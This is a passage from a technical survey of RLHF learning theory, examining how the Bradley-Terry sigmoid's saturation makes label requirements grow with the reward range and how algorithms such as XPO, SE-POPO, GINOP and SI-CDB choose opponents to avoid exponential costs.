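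The benefit persists when only the final choice counts. In *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026), the learner experiments freely for T rounds and then recommends one option. The expected shortfall of that option, called simple regret, is of order d/√(κ*T) in the worst case, and one of the paper's algorithms achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Some problems are much easier than the worst case. An option with a success rate near 50% may be informative to try even if it would be a poor recommendation, and adding such options to a simulated problem substantially reduced the number of rounds the paper's algorithms needed.

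### Does a flat curve help with comparisons?

In a logistic bandit, the payoff is the success probability, whereas RLHF uses choice probabilities only as evidence about rewards, and theorists usually measure its regret in reward. The lower-bound proof in *Learning What to Recommend* shows how much the choice of measure matters. After T rounds, the learner still can't detect reward differences of about d√(κ*/T). Multiplying by the slope of the logistic function, 1/κ*, converts this to a loss of d/√(κ*T) in probability.

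With 10 features and a million rounds, raising κ* from 4 to 1,000 lowers the loss in probability from 0.005 to 0.0003 but raises the loss in reward from 0.02 to 0.32. The learner's reward estimates are less accurate when κ* is 1,000, and it does well only because the errors hardly affect the success rate.

In the earlier example, a developer who chooses the good answer with a reward of 5 over the one with a reward of 6 loses a full unit of reward, but only 0.4 percentage points of win rate against the weak answer. If the developer cares only about the win rate against that opponent, the mistake is trivial and the optimistic bandit results apply. But the mistake matters to users, most of whom would prefer the better answer if they saw both.

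An advert's click rate depends only on the advert, so a learner that keeps showing the best advert stays on the same part of the sigmoid. In comparisons, the win rate also depends on the opponent. Once a learner compares the best answer with others nearly as good, the win rates are near 50%, where the sigmoid is steepest and κ* would be about 4. The long-run benefit then disappears, even when measured in probability.

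### Regret bounds that depend on variance

Di and colleagues tried to prove the benefit of consistent labels for comparisons themselves. Their dueling-bandit algorithm learns faster when picks have low variance, and they count regret in reward. With κ defined as before, the main term of their bound is

κd√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_T²),

where σ_t² is the variance of the pick in round t. A second term doesn't grow with √T but does grow as κ². The abstract gives the bound without κ, which makes consistent labels look purely beneficial. For perfectly deterministic comparisons, Di and colleagues state a regret of order d, whatever the number of rounds.

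Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, low variance and large κ go together. The variance of a pick equals the slope of the sigmoid, so it can't be below 1/κ. Even if every comparison were as one-sided as possible, the variances would add up to T/κ, and the main term would be

κd√(T/κ) = d√(κT).

With 10 features and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 75,000 for a reward range of 4 and 330,000 for a range of 7. Perfectly deterministic comparisons would require infinite reward gaps and an infinite κ. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that regret must grow this way. Later algorithms avoid much of the growth by choosing opponents differently. But because the bound grows with the reward range, it can't show that a wider range makes learning easier.

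In the simulation, regret fell as preferences became more one-sided. Each option had five features set to +1 or −1, giving 32 options, and the true weights were multiplied by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, with the lowest regret at 4. But the best option in this set-up is the one whose features match the signs of the five weights, so the learner doesn't need to know how large the weights are. Comparing two options that differ in a single feature reveals the sign of its weight, and stronger preferences reveal it sooner. The simulation therefore tests how fast the algorithm learns an order, and consistent labels should speed up that learning.

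*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) extends the approach to rewards modelled by neural networks. Its bound is of order d√(σ₁² + … + σ_T²) + √(dT). The second term doesn't depend on the variances, so it remains however consistent the judges are.

### Are even splits always informative?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels give the most information about the size of a gap when judges split evenly and little when the labels are one-sided, so a developer might look for pairs that split judges evenly. But judges can also split evenly because they aren't paying attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as when one answer contains a subtle error that a hurried judge doesn't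 notice.

In Xing's model, the log-odds of a pick are the true reward gap multiplied by an attention factor a, plus a possible tilt towards, say, the longer answer. If a is 0 and there is no tilt, judges pick at random and a label carries no information about the gap. Otherwise the Fisher information in one label is

a² × p(1 − p),

where p is the observed choice probability. Take a pair with a true gap of 4.60, which attentive judges would split 99 to 1. With a = 0.1, judges split it about 61 to 39. Each label then has an information value of 0.0024, compared with 0.0099 from attentive judges. The nearly even split is a quarter as informative as the one-sided one.

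This calculation assumes that the developer knows a. If not, the labels determine only the product of attention and gap. A 61% preference could mean a gap of 0.46 with full attention or a gap of 4.60 with a tenth of it, and more labels from the same judges can't separate the two. When attention is low, the number of labels needed even to find the order grows as 1/a².

When judges' attention varies between pairs, the estimated rewards can also be in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Of the judges, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but 88% prefer B to C because that difference is easy to see. Every majority is correct, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B above A. The error comes from the most consistent comparison, because B's large win over C raises B's estimated reward.

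Xing's first piece of evidence is a dataset of 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps in closeness are known. The steepness of the curve relating gaps to choices varied sixfold between participants, so the same gap produced much more consistent choices from some people than from others. One label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The 0.0001 figure is partly a result of the balanced design, in which either bar was equally likely to be the closer one. Repeated choices on the same pair would reveal more about the size of the gap if the judge's attention were known.

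The second piece of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. Using 15,001 votes on 32 models, Xing tested whether one score per model could explain the results. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it has other possible explanations because the votes pool many prompts and users with different tastes.

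Choosing different pairs doesn't help if the judges are just as inattentive to the new ones. A developer who finds an even split could instead show the same pair to judges with more time, relevant expertise or a list of facts to check. If these judges also split evenly, the answers are probably close, but if nearly all of them pick the same answer, the first judges had missed something.

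## Why do guarantees for RLHF grow exponentially with the reward range?

Many guarantees for RLHF bound the number of labels a method needs to learn a policy within ε of the best one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this bound usually grows exponentially with the reward range R. The exponential enters where a proof converts errors in choice probability into errors in reward. The number of labels needed does grow this fast when nearly all of them come from comparisons with a much weaker answer, but when the data include closer pairs, the exponential mostly comes from looseness in the proof.

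Some guarantees contain another exponential factor, in R/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. This factor concerns answers the learner rarely tries, and it can appear even when judges give numerical scores.

### From errors in probability to errors in reward

Each label records only a win or a loss, so fitting a reward function to the labels directly controls only how well it predicts them. With n labels and d parameters, the predicted choice probabilities are typically off by about √(d/n) on pairs like those in the data, however large the reward gaps are.

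The next step converts this into an error in reward. If the fitted gap is a and the true gap is b, then σ(a) − σ(b) equals a − b times the slope of the sigmoid at some point between them. That slope is at least 1/κ, so

|a − b| ≤ κ × |σ(a) − σ(b)|.

In the proof, estimating the gap to within ε requires probabilities accurate to ε/κ, which takes about dκ²/ε² labels. Since κ grows as e^R, the number of labels grows as e^(2R).

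In the earlier example with rewards of 6, 5 and 0, an error of 0.42 percentage points in the win rate against the weak answer changes the estimated reward gap by a full unit. Near an even split, the same error would change it by only 0.017.

This argument's estimate of the number of comparisons needed is too high by roughly a factor of κ, because it leaves out the lower noise of one-sided labels. With that included, a single large gap requires about κ/ε² comparisons, and even that figure assumes the most one-sided pair possible. The sharper bounds for logistic bandits don't apply, because mistakes here are measured in reward.

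Wang, Liu and Jin turn the conversion into an algorithm in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* The algorithm supplies numerical rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning method. When the method needs the reward of a new answer, the algorithm checks whether all the reward functions that fit the labels so far give it roughly the same reward. If they don't, judges compare the new answer many times with a randomly drawn answer, which stays the same throughout, and the algorithm inverts the sigmoid to turn the share of wins into a reward. The number of labels in the guarantee grows as κ². A randomly drawn opponent is often weak, so at least part of this growth is probably real.

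They also prove that if the slope has no lower bound, the best policy can be impossible to identify. This can happen with an error-free judge, whose choices reveal only the order of the answers. The order is enough to find the best answer to a prompt, but not to choose between a policy that always gives a middling answer and one that gives the best answer half the time and the worst otherwise. The result shows that some decisions require knowing the sizes of rewards, but not that finding the best answer must take many comparisons.

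### Guarantees for a fixed dataset

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood and measure the error on the feature differences that occur in the dataset. With n labels, the error is at most of order

√(d/n) / γ,

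where γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, or 1/κ. Their rewards lie between −LB and LB, so R = 2LB. The theorem for single pairs gives γ in terms of e^(LB), and the one for rankings split into pairs gives it in terms of e^(2LB). The second version matches their assumptions, because two rewards in that interval can differ by 2LB. Either way, the number of labels is proportional to 1/γ², so with the second version it grows as e^(2R).

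An accurate fit on the dataset's pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. The fit may badly overestimate the reward of an answer that rarely appears, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward will then choose that answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which such a policy loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many labels the dataset has. The failure comes from missing data, not saturation. To fix it, they score each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the labels. The chosen policy then falls short of the best policy by at most the error above multiplied by a coverage term, which is small when the dataset contains comparisons relevant to the best policy's answers.

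Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains no factor for the reward range. They describe their method as optimal up to constant factors, but this treats κ as a constant. The numbers of labels in the two bounds differ by a factor of κ², which is about 3,200 at R = 4 and 1.2 million at R = 7.

Which bound is closer to the truth depends on the dataset. Suppose every comparison is between one of two good answers and a weak answer whose reward is 0. One good answer has a reward of R and the other R − 1, and a method has to work out which is which. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which limits how well any test can tell two hypotheses apart, implies that every method needs at least about e^R labels to be right 90% of the time, whichever answer is better. The minimum is about 430 labels at R = 6 and 23,500 at R = 10. With a fixed dataset, the developer can't compare the good answers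 with anything else, so only other information about them would help.

If the dataset compares the two good answers directly, about 35 labels are enough at any R. The bound in Zhu and colleagues barely distinguishes these two datasets, because its coverage term depends on how the features in a pair differ, not on how one-sided the pair is. By that measure, one direct comparison is worth four comparisons with the weak answer, but by Fisher information at R = 6 it is worth about 220. The bound then multiplies both label requirements by the same κ², which greatly overstates how many direct comparisons are needed.

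### XPO and the question it left open

An online learner can collect new comparisons during training, so it might avoid this exponential growth. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proposes XPO, an algorithm that adds one term to DPO's loss. In each round, XPO draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The extra term lowers the probability of answers sampled from the reference policy, which pushes the trained policy towards answers it hasn't generated. This is a form of optimism, which means treating uncertain options as if they were as good as the data allow.

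After T labels, XPO's shortfall is at most of order

e^(2R) × √(C/T),

leaving out logarithms and factors that grow only polynomially with the rewards. C measures how hard it is for a single distribution of answers to cover everything the candidate policies might write. The number of labels for a given accuracy therefore grows as e^(4R). The next table compares the exponential factors alone, so its entries are not complete label counts.

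| Result | Factor in the number of labels | R = 4 | R = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring one gap directly | κ | 57 | 1,099 |
| Fixed dataset (Zhu and colleagues) | κ² | 3,200 | 1.2 million |
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | e^(4R) | 8.9 million | 1.4 trillion |

Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees for this setting contain it. The dependence is intrinsic to measuring a large reward gap directly, but finding the best answer doesn't require such a measurement. Their theorem also suggests that the proof doesn't account for how informative the labels are. The theorem still holds, with the same factor e^(2R), if the second answer comes from another fixed policy or from a mixture of all the policies trained so far, even though these could be much stronger than the reference policy and yield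 much more informative labels.

According to Chen and colleagues, the XPO team suspected exponential growth might be unavoidable and left open whether any online algorithm could stay efficient when the reward range is large. Chen and colleagues answer yes with SE-POPO, an algorithm that replaces the opponent as training proceeds.

XPO's guarantee does avoid a different exponential, one in 1/β that affects online DPO. Online DPO draws both answers from the current policy and has no term that encourages exploration, so if the reference policy rarely writes the best answer, training may never come across it. Xie and colleagues give an example with only two answers in which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. This is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, the two values that worked best for InstructGPT.

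### When exploration misses the best answer

Upper bounds can't show whether an algorithm fails, but *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that two ways of choosing pairs to compare can waste an exponentially long time.

Their first result concerns VPO, an algorithm by Cen and colleagues that draws both answers from the current policy. VPO is optimistic too. Among reward functions that fit the labels well, it favours those under which the best policy would beat a fixed baseline policy by a wide margin.

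In the example, a prompt has three possible answers. A has a reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. The reference policy writes each a third of the time, and the baseline mostly writes A. The failure then develops as follows:

1. There is a 4 in 9 chance that neither answer in the first pair is A, in which case the label carries no information about A.
2. The optimistic fit gives A the lowest reward allowed, 0, and gives B or C the highest, R, because this makes the margin over the baseline as wide as possible.
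3. The new policy writes A with a probability below e^(−R/β), so the next pair almost certainly leaves out A as well.

With probability at least 16%, this cycle lasts ½e^(R/β) rounds, and the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best throughout. At R = 4 and β = 0.2, that is about 240 million rounds.

Saturation does not cause this. The true gap between A and the other answers is 1, so judges would pick A 73% of the time, and a few dozen such comparisons would show that A is better. R is only the highest reward that the algorithm considers possible. VPO's optimism makes the policy favour B and C because their gaps to A are uncertain, but comparing B with C does not reduce that uncertainty.

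The example depends on A being absent from the first pair. If the developer started with a batch of ten pairs from the reference policy, the chance that none included A would be 0.03%. Such a batch helps less when the reference policy rarely writes the best answer, which is when developers most need exploration.

### When the opponent almost always loses

A natural fix is to draw the second answer from the baseline, so that the labels measure the gap that optimism depends on. XPO and a similar algorithm, SELM, do this with the reference policy as the baseline. Li and Yan's second result shows how this fix can fail when the reference policy is weak.

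The three answers now have rewards of 0, R and R − 2. The reference policy assigns probability 1/κ′ to each of the two good answers and the remaining probability to the bad one. κ′ measures how far the reference policy departs from human preference. Li and Yan call it κ, but it is unrelated to the κ that describes the slope of the sigmoid.

When R and κ′ are both large, the opponent is nearly always the bad answer, and it nearly always loses. The labels show that both good answers beat it but not which of the two is better. An optimistic fit gives both the maximum reward, and the policy divides its weight evenly between them. For β up to 1 and κ′ between 4 and e^(R/β), Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 1/64, the policy stays at least 0.01 below the best until round

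min(κ′, ½e^R).

If κ′ is large enough, this is about 550 rounds at R = 7 and 11,000 at R = 10.

The constants 1/64 and 0.01 are both rough. The proof doesn't fully justify 1/64, because it uses a gap of R − 1 where the example has R − 2. Reducing the second limit from ½e^R to ½e^(R − 1) fixes this, and the growth is still exponential. The constant 0.01 is very cautious. When κ′ is well below its ceiling and β = 0.1, a policy that splits its weight evenly is about 0.93 below the best, even after allowing for the penalty.

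Here saturation does cause the failure. The second answer in each pair comes from the reference policy, which hardly ever writes a good one, so the best and second-best answers both win almost every comparison and are hard to tell apart. If judges compared the two directly, they would prefer the best one 88% of the time, and the majority of three comparisons would be right 96% of the time.

The failure also requires a poor reference policy. If κ′ is 20, that policy produces a good answer one time in ten, and the proven delay is only 20 rounds, however large R is. A model trained by imitation may produce acceptable chat answers often enough to avoid the failure, but it might solve a hard mathematics problem only once in thousands of attempts.

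Both results concern particular sampling rules, used with optimism relative to a fixed baseline. They don't show that every online algorithm needs exponentially many labels, and Li and Yan avoid the exponential in R by drawing the opponent from the previous round's policy. The results also don't show that XPO's guarantee is tight. At R = 7, the proven delay is about 550 rounds, while the factor in the guarantee is 1.4 trillion.

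### Greedy sampling and the exponential in 1/β

Some recent guarantees contain no e^R because they fix the reward range at 1. This keeps κ at or below 5.1, so saturation has little effect, but the guarantees can still contain a factor exponential in 1/β.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies greedy sampling, an algorithm that does not use optimism. The algorithm fits a reward function, computes the best policy for it under the usual penalty, and draws one answer from this policy and one from the reference policy. Its regret grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds T, compared with √T for many earlier algorithms. The regret bound contains a factor of e^η, where η is 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty.

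Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, a paper from September 2026, find on retracing the proof that the factor is really ηe^(2η). Their new bound keeps it but removes the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new answers can surprise a learner, which can be very large for flexible reward models. Up to constants, the regret is at most

ηe^(2η) × log T × log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

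The exponential growth comes from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(ηr) and then rescales. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the result is between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference probability. Two such policies can therefore differ by a factor of up to e^(2η) in the probability they assign to an answer. The labels measure the fitted reward's accuracy on answers from past policies, but the proof depends on its accuracy on answers from the current policy. If the fitted reward is wrong for an answer that has become e^(2η) times more common, the average error can grow by the same factor.

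This step doesn't involve the slope of the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor for a learner that receives numerical scores instead of comparisons. That factor, e^(2η), is 7.4 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.2 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

Adding a bonus for uncertain answers removes the exponential factor. For comparisons, Wang and colleagues bound the regret of an algorithm with this bonus by the smaller of ηD and √(DT), up to logarithmic factors, where D is the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling has the better bound when D is larger than e^(2η) log T, which is about 100 with β = 1 and a million rounds.

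The simulations only partly agree on when greedy sampling is better. Wang and colleagues used numerical scores and ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three prompts and three answers. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but using the bonus led to lower regret under a weak penalty. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, which used comparisons and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic algorithms.

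Greedy sampling draws its second answer from the reference policy, the same rule that fails in Li and Yan's second example. The results are consistent because that example requires a reward range of at least 2. With a range of 1, even the worst answer beats the best one 27% of the time, so every comparison is informative.

The exponential in η also appears for fixed datasets. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy training comes within ε of the best policy if the number of labels is at least of order ηe^(2η)/ε times a coverage term. This bound grows as 1/ε, more slowly than the 1/ε² in older bounds, but the reward range is again fixed at 1.

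Rescaling rewards to fit this range doesn't avoid saturation. If the true gaps run up to 7 and all rewards are divided by 7, the choice probability becomes σ(7 × rescaled gap), so the largest gaps still fall on the flat part of the curve. For a general range R, the ratio between policies can reach e^(2R/β), and converting probabilities to rewards still introduces a factor of at least κ. At R = 7 and β = 1, these factors are about 1.2 million and 1,100, and a guarantee that uses both steps would multiply them.

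## Can a better choice of opponent remove the exponential cost?

An online learner can avoid one-sided comparisons by choosing opponents about as good as the answer it wants to judge, but it doesn't know in advance how good any answer is. Four recent algorithms deal with this in different ways. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed SE-POPO, and Li and Yan proposed an unnamed algorithm. Zhang and colleagues proposed SI-CDB in September 2026, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proposed GINOP.

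| Algorithm | Answers compared in each round | What stays exponential in the reward range |
|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO | One from the current policy, one from a policy that changes about R times | Nothing, under a linear model of preferences |
| Li and Yan | One from the current policy, one from the previous round's policy | Nothing, for problems without prompts |
| SI-CDB | The answer with the highest estimated reward and an optimistic rival | A term that grows as log T |
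| GINOP | The pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards and uncertainty | A lower-order term |

In all four guarantees, the exponential factor no longer multiplies the term that dominates as the number of labels grows. A better choice of opponent therefore removes the exponential cost if the learner has enough labels. With the number of labels developers usually collect, however, the remaining terms can still be larger than the ones the proofs improved.

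### SE-POPO replaces the opponent in stages

SE-POPO runs a simpler algorithm, POPO, several times. POPO has a fixed opponent policy and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a prompt, one answer from the current policy and one from the opponent policy.
2. A judge picks one of the two.
3. It refits the current policy to all the labels so far, by maximizing DPO's log-likelihood plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the probability, under the fitted rewards, that the policy's answers beat the opponent's.

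Like XPO, POPO is optimistic, but about win probabilities instead of rewards. Suppose the labels show only that an answer's reward is between 6 and 10 units above a weak opponent's. Assuming the top of that range instead of the bottom raises the answer's estimated reward by 4 units but its estimated win probability by only 0.24 percentage points. POPO's optimism therefore does little to encourage exploring a difference that comparisons with this opponent can't measure.

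Chen and colleagues prove that, after T labels, POPO's average win rate against the opponent is within about √(d/T) of the best policy's, where d is the number of features in their model of preferences. This bound doesn't depend on the reward range. But a small shortfall in win rate can correspond to a large shortfall in reward, as with the two good answers judged against a weak one.

A lemma shows when the conversion is safe. Let y* be the best answer to a prompt, y the answer to be judged and y′ the opponent's answer. If y is at most 1 above y′ in reward, then

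r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

At a lead of 1, y wins 73% of the time, so a better answer can win up to 27 percentage points more often. The constant 20 is larger than necessary, and checking the sigmoid directly shows that 5.1 is enough.

The remaining problem is to find such an opponent, since the reference policy's answers may be much worse than the best answer. SE-POPO runs POPO for a while, makes the resulting policy the new opponent, and repeats the process.

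To see why this works, take a single prompt whose best answer has a reward 10 higher than the reference policy's. Suppose each stage continues until the policy's win rate against the opponent is within 10 percentage points of the best answer's win rate against that opponent.

| Stage | Opponent's reward | Best answer's win rate | New policy's win rate | New policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
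| 1 | 0 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 99.6% | 89.6% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 96.9% | 86.9% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 82.6% | 72.6% | 9.4 |

Measuring a win rate to within 10 points takes few labels, and five stages bring the policy within 0.6 of the best answer. With the original opponent, the learner would have to detect a difference of 0.004 points to get as close. SE-POPO in effect builds the chain of intermediate answers described earlier, without needing to know their rewards beforehand.

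### How much does R^7 save?

SE-POPO uses R stages, rounded up. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the total number of labels needed to come within ε of the best policy is of order

dR^7/ε²,

leaving out logarithms and the factor for the number of candidate reward functions. The lemma by itself would give R² for a stage with a good opponent. The higher power presumably comes from the difference between averages and individual prompts. A stage guarantees a high win rate only on average, so the next opponent may still be weak on some prompts, and POPO's output is a mixture of all the policies it went through, including the early ones.

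Being polynomial doesn't make the bound small. The next table compares the factors that depend on the reward range.

| Reward range | SE-POPO (R^7) | One gap measured directly (κ) | XPO (e^(4R)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,400 | 57 | 8.9 million |
| 7 | 824,000 | 1,099 | 1.4 trillion |
| 10 | 10 million | 22,000 | 235 quadrillion |
| 25 | 6.1 billion | 72 billion | Over 10^43 |

SE-POPO's factor is smaller than XPO's at every range R. But it is smaller than κ only when R exceeds about 21.5, where judges would pick the worst answer less than once in two billion comparisons. For any plausible range, the theorem is better evidence that exponential growth is avoidable than that SE-POPO needs few labels. Like most such bounds, it probably far overstates the number of labels needed.

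The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. With 100,000 labels, β should be well below 0.003, which leaves almost no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The reference policy must also write good answers with some reasonable probability, though this probability matters only logarithmically. If it writes the best answer once in 1,000 attempts, the relevant quantity is log 1,000, or 6.9.

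The linear model of preferences is harder to interpret. It assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another is a weighted sum of d features of the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is a sigmoid of the reward gap, so a reward that is linear in 10 features doesn't give preferences that are linear in 10 features. Giving each pair its own feature always satisfies the assumption, but 50 possible answers to a single prompt then require 1,225 features. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other models by replacing d with a general measure of complexity, which could itself be large.

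### What do SE-POPO's experiments test?

The bonus in POPO's theory requires new answers from the policy at every training step, which was too slow for a language model. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the part that makes the opponent's answers less likely. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a divergence from the reference policy, so the guarantee still holds when β is small. They also tried reweighting the opponent's answers instead of generating new ones, but this performed very poorly.

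They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, took prompts from UltraFeedback and used a reward model as the judge. Each method ran for three iterations, and the table gives results after the third. The win rates, judged by the same reward model, are for held-out UltraFeedback prompts and for prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The AlpacaEval 2 score uses a different AI judge and corrects for response length.

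| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO scored highest on every measure of quality, but on held-out prompts it led XPO by 0.3 points and iterative DPO by 1.0. The results table has no error bars. The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2, but Chen and colleagues give little weight to public benchmarks because they use a different judge from the one used in training. The 8-billion-parameter SE-POPO model also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which got 39.3, so the score is a poor guide to general ability. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO was best on four, iterative DPO on three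 and XPO on two.

This comparison is weak evidence about the choice of opponent, because iterative DPO already draws both answers from the latest policy. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the opponent directly by running iterative DPO either with both answers from the latest policy or with one of them from the reference policy.

| Source of the second answer | Win rate over the reference model, iteration 2 | Win rate, iteration 3 | Average reward, iteration 2 | Average reward, iteration 3 |
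|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 87.0% | 91.2% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| Reference policy | 86.8% | 89.4% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

The paper prints the two average rewards for iteration 3 in the reverse of the order used here. That is probably a mistake, because the main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO and, according to the text, the reference opponent held the model back. In the order used here, the latest policy was the better opponent by 2.6 units of reward, but the win rates differed by less than two points, as would be expected under saturation.

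None of the experiments varies the reward range, so they can't show whether the number of labels needed grows polynomially or exponentially with it. The size of the range is also unclear. If all pairs were alike, an 89% win rate would imply a reward gap of 2.1, and each label would carry 38% as much information as one from an evenly matched pair. The reward model's scores suggest larger gaps. SE-POPO's average score on AlpacaEval prompts rose by 6.3 between its first and third iterations, which would correspond to a 99.8% preference if the scores are on the log-odds scale. But reward models often exaggerate gaps, and the judge's choices may depend on a different scale.

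The prompts are another limitation, because Chen and colleagues motivate the algorithm with questions that have a single correct answer, but UltraFeedback contains mostly general requests. A more direct test would use problems with checkable solutions, vary how far the reference policy falls short of the best answer, and count the labels each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

### Comparing each policy with its predecessor

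Li and Yan replace the opponent after every label. In each round, they draw one answer from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy. They then refit the rewards, favouring reward functions that fit the labels well and give some new policy a much higher score than the current one, after subtracting the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The best policy for the fitted rewards becomes the next policy.

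This avoids both failures they found in earlier algorithms. In one example, VPO kept producing the poor answers B and C because it never compared them with the good answer A. Under the new rule, once the current policy produces only B and C, the largest remaining uncertainty is how much better A is than they are. The optimistic fit therefore gives A a high reward, and the next pair is likely to include it.

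In the other example, the opponent was nearly always a bad answer, so two good answers with a gap of 2 looked equally strong. Under the new rule, the policy still begins by writing both good answers about equally often. But in the next round the opponent also comes from a policy that writes good answers, so about half the pairs compare the two directly.

Their regret bound is of order

κ′^β × T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

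multiplied by a polynomial in the reward range, the number of possible answers and log T. There is also a term that doesn't grow as a power of T. As before, κ′ measures how far the reference policy departs from human preference.

The bound grows as √T, the usual rate, at β = 0 and as T^(2/3) at β = 1. Reaching an average loss of ε per round therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² labels at β = 0 and 1/ε³ at β = 1. The difference is minor at the small values of β that developers typically use. With a million labels, the faster growth multiplies the bound by 10 at β = 1, by 1.4 at β = 0.1 and by 1.07 at β = 0.02.

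A small β also limits the harm from a poor reference policy. If κ′ is 10,000, the factor κ′^β is 10,000 at β = 1 but only about 2.5 at β = 0.1. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without exponential terms must have a slower rate when β is positive. They leave open whether their rate is the best possible.

A more serious limit is that the proof covers only a single prompt with A possible answers that share no features. At β = 0 the bound is at least of order A²R√T. A learner can't lose more than R per round, or RT in total, so the bound is informative only when T exceeds A⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels for 10 answers and 100 million for 100 answers. A language model can write far more than 100 answers, so a useful guarantee would have to account for what similar answers have in common. Li and Yan name the extension to prompts as an open problem.

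### Choosing the opponent answer by answer

SE-POPO and Li and Yan's algorithm choose a policy and sample the opponent's answer from it, while SI-CDB and GINOP choose the answers directly. The latter two fit a reward function r̂ by maximum likelihood and keep as plausible alternatives all reward functions whose log loss on the labels so far is within a width w of r̂'s. The class of candidate reward functions can be flexible, but it must contain the true one.

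SI-CDB takes as its first answer, a, the one with the highest estimated reward. It chooses the opponent b to maximize

r̂(b) + 2 × [largest plausible lead of b over a − estimated lead of b over a].

The estimated lead is usually negative, since a is the current favourite. To be chosen, an opponent therefore needs a high estimated reward, or enough uncertainty that its true reward could be much higher than estimated. Suppose one rival has an estimated reward of 5 and its lead could be 1.5 higher than estimated, while another has an estimated reward of 0 and its lead could be 3 higher. They score 8 and 6, so SI-CDB picks the first rival, whose reward is probably close to a's.

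GINOP chooses both answers together. It looks for the pair that maximizes

r̂(a) + r̂(b) + (disagreement among plausible reward functions about the gap between a and b).

The disagreement is zero when a and b are the same answer, so GINOP is less likely to compare an answer with itself while uncertainty is high. As the uncertainty shrinks, the rewards dominate and both answers approach the best one. GINOP assumes a fixed set of answers, whereas SI-CDB allows a new prompt in each round.

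Both algorithms count the regret of both answers, so choosing an opponent far worse than the best answer adds a lot of regret. This discourages the comparisons that carry little information. Zhang and colleagues argue that counting both answers is crucial to their analysis, even when only the quality of the first answer matters.

The regret analysis of SI-CDB splits the rounds according to how wrong the fitted and optimistic reward functions are about the reward gap between the two answers. Rounds with small errors produce most of the regret in the long run, and their total regret depends only polynomially on the reward range R. The number of rounds with large errors can be exponential in R but grows only logarithmically with the total number of rounds T, so the regret bound has no term that multiplies an exponential in R by a power of T.

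Ben Yahmed and colleagues give GINOP's regret as being of order

√(D × log N × T / s) + κΓ_T,

leaving out logarithms. D is a form of the eluder dimension, N is roughly the number of reward functions that the learner could tell apart, and Γ_T is a lower-order term that depends on the problem. The slope s is that of the sigmoid when the learner makes the best possible choice, which is to compare the best answer with itself. The gap is then zero and s is 1/4, however wide the reward range is. The conventional definition of D would reintroduce κ, so Ben Yahmed and colleagues devised a version that takes the local slope into account.

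### How long does a weak opponent stay in play?

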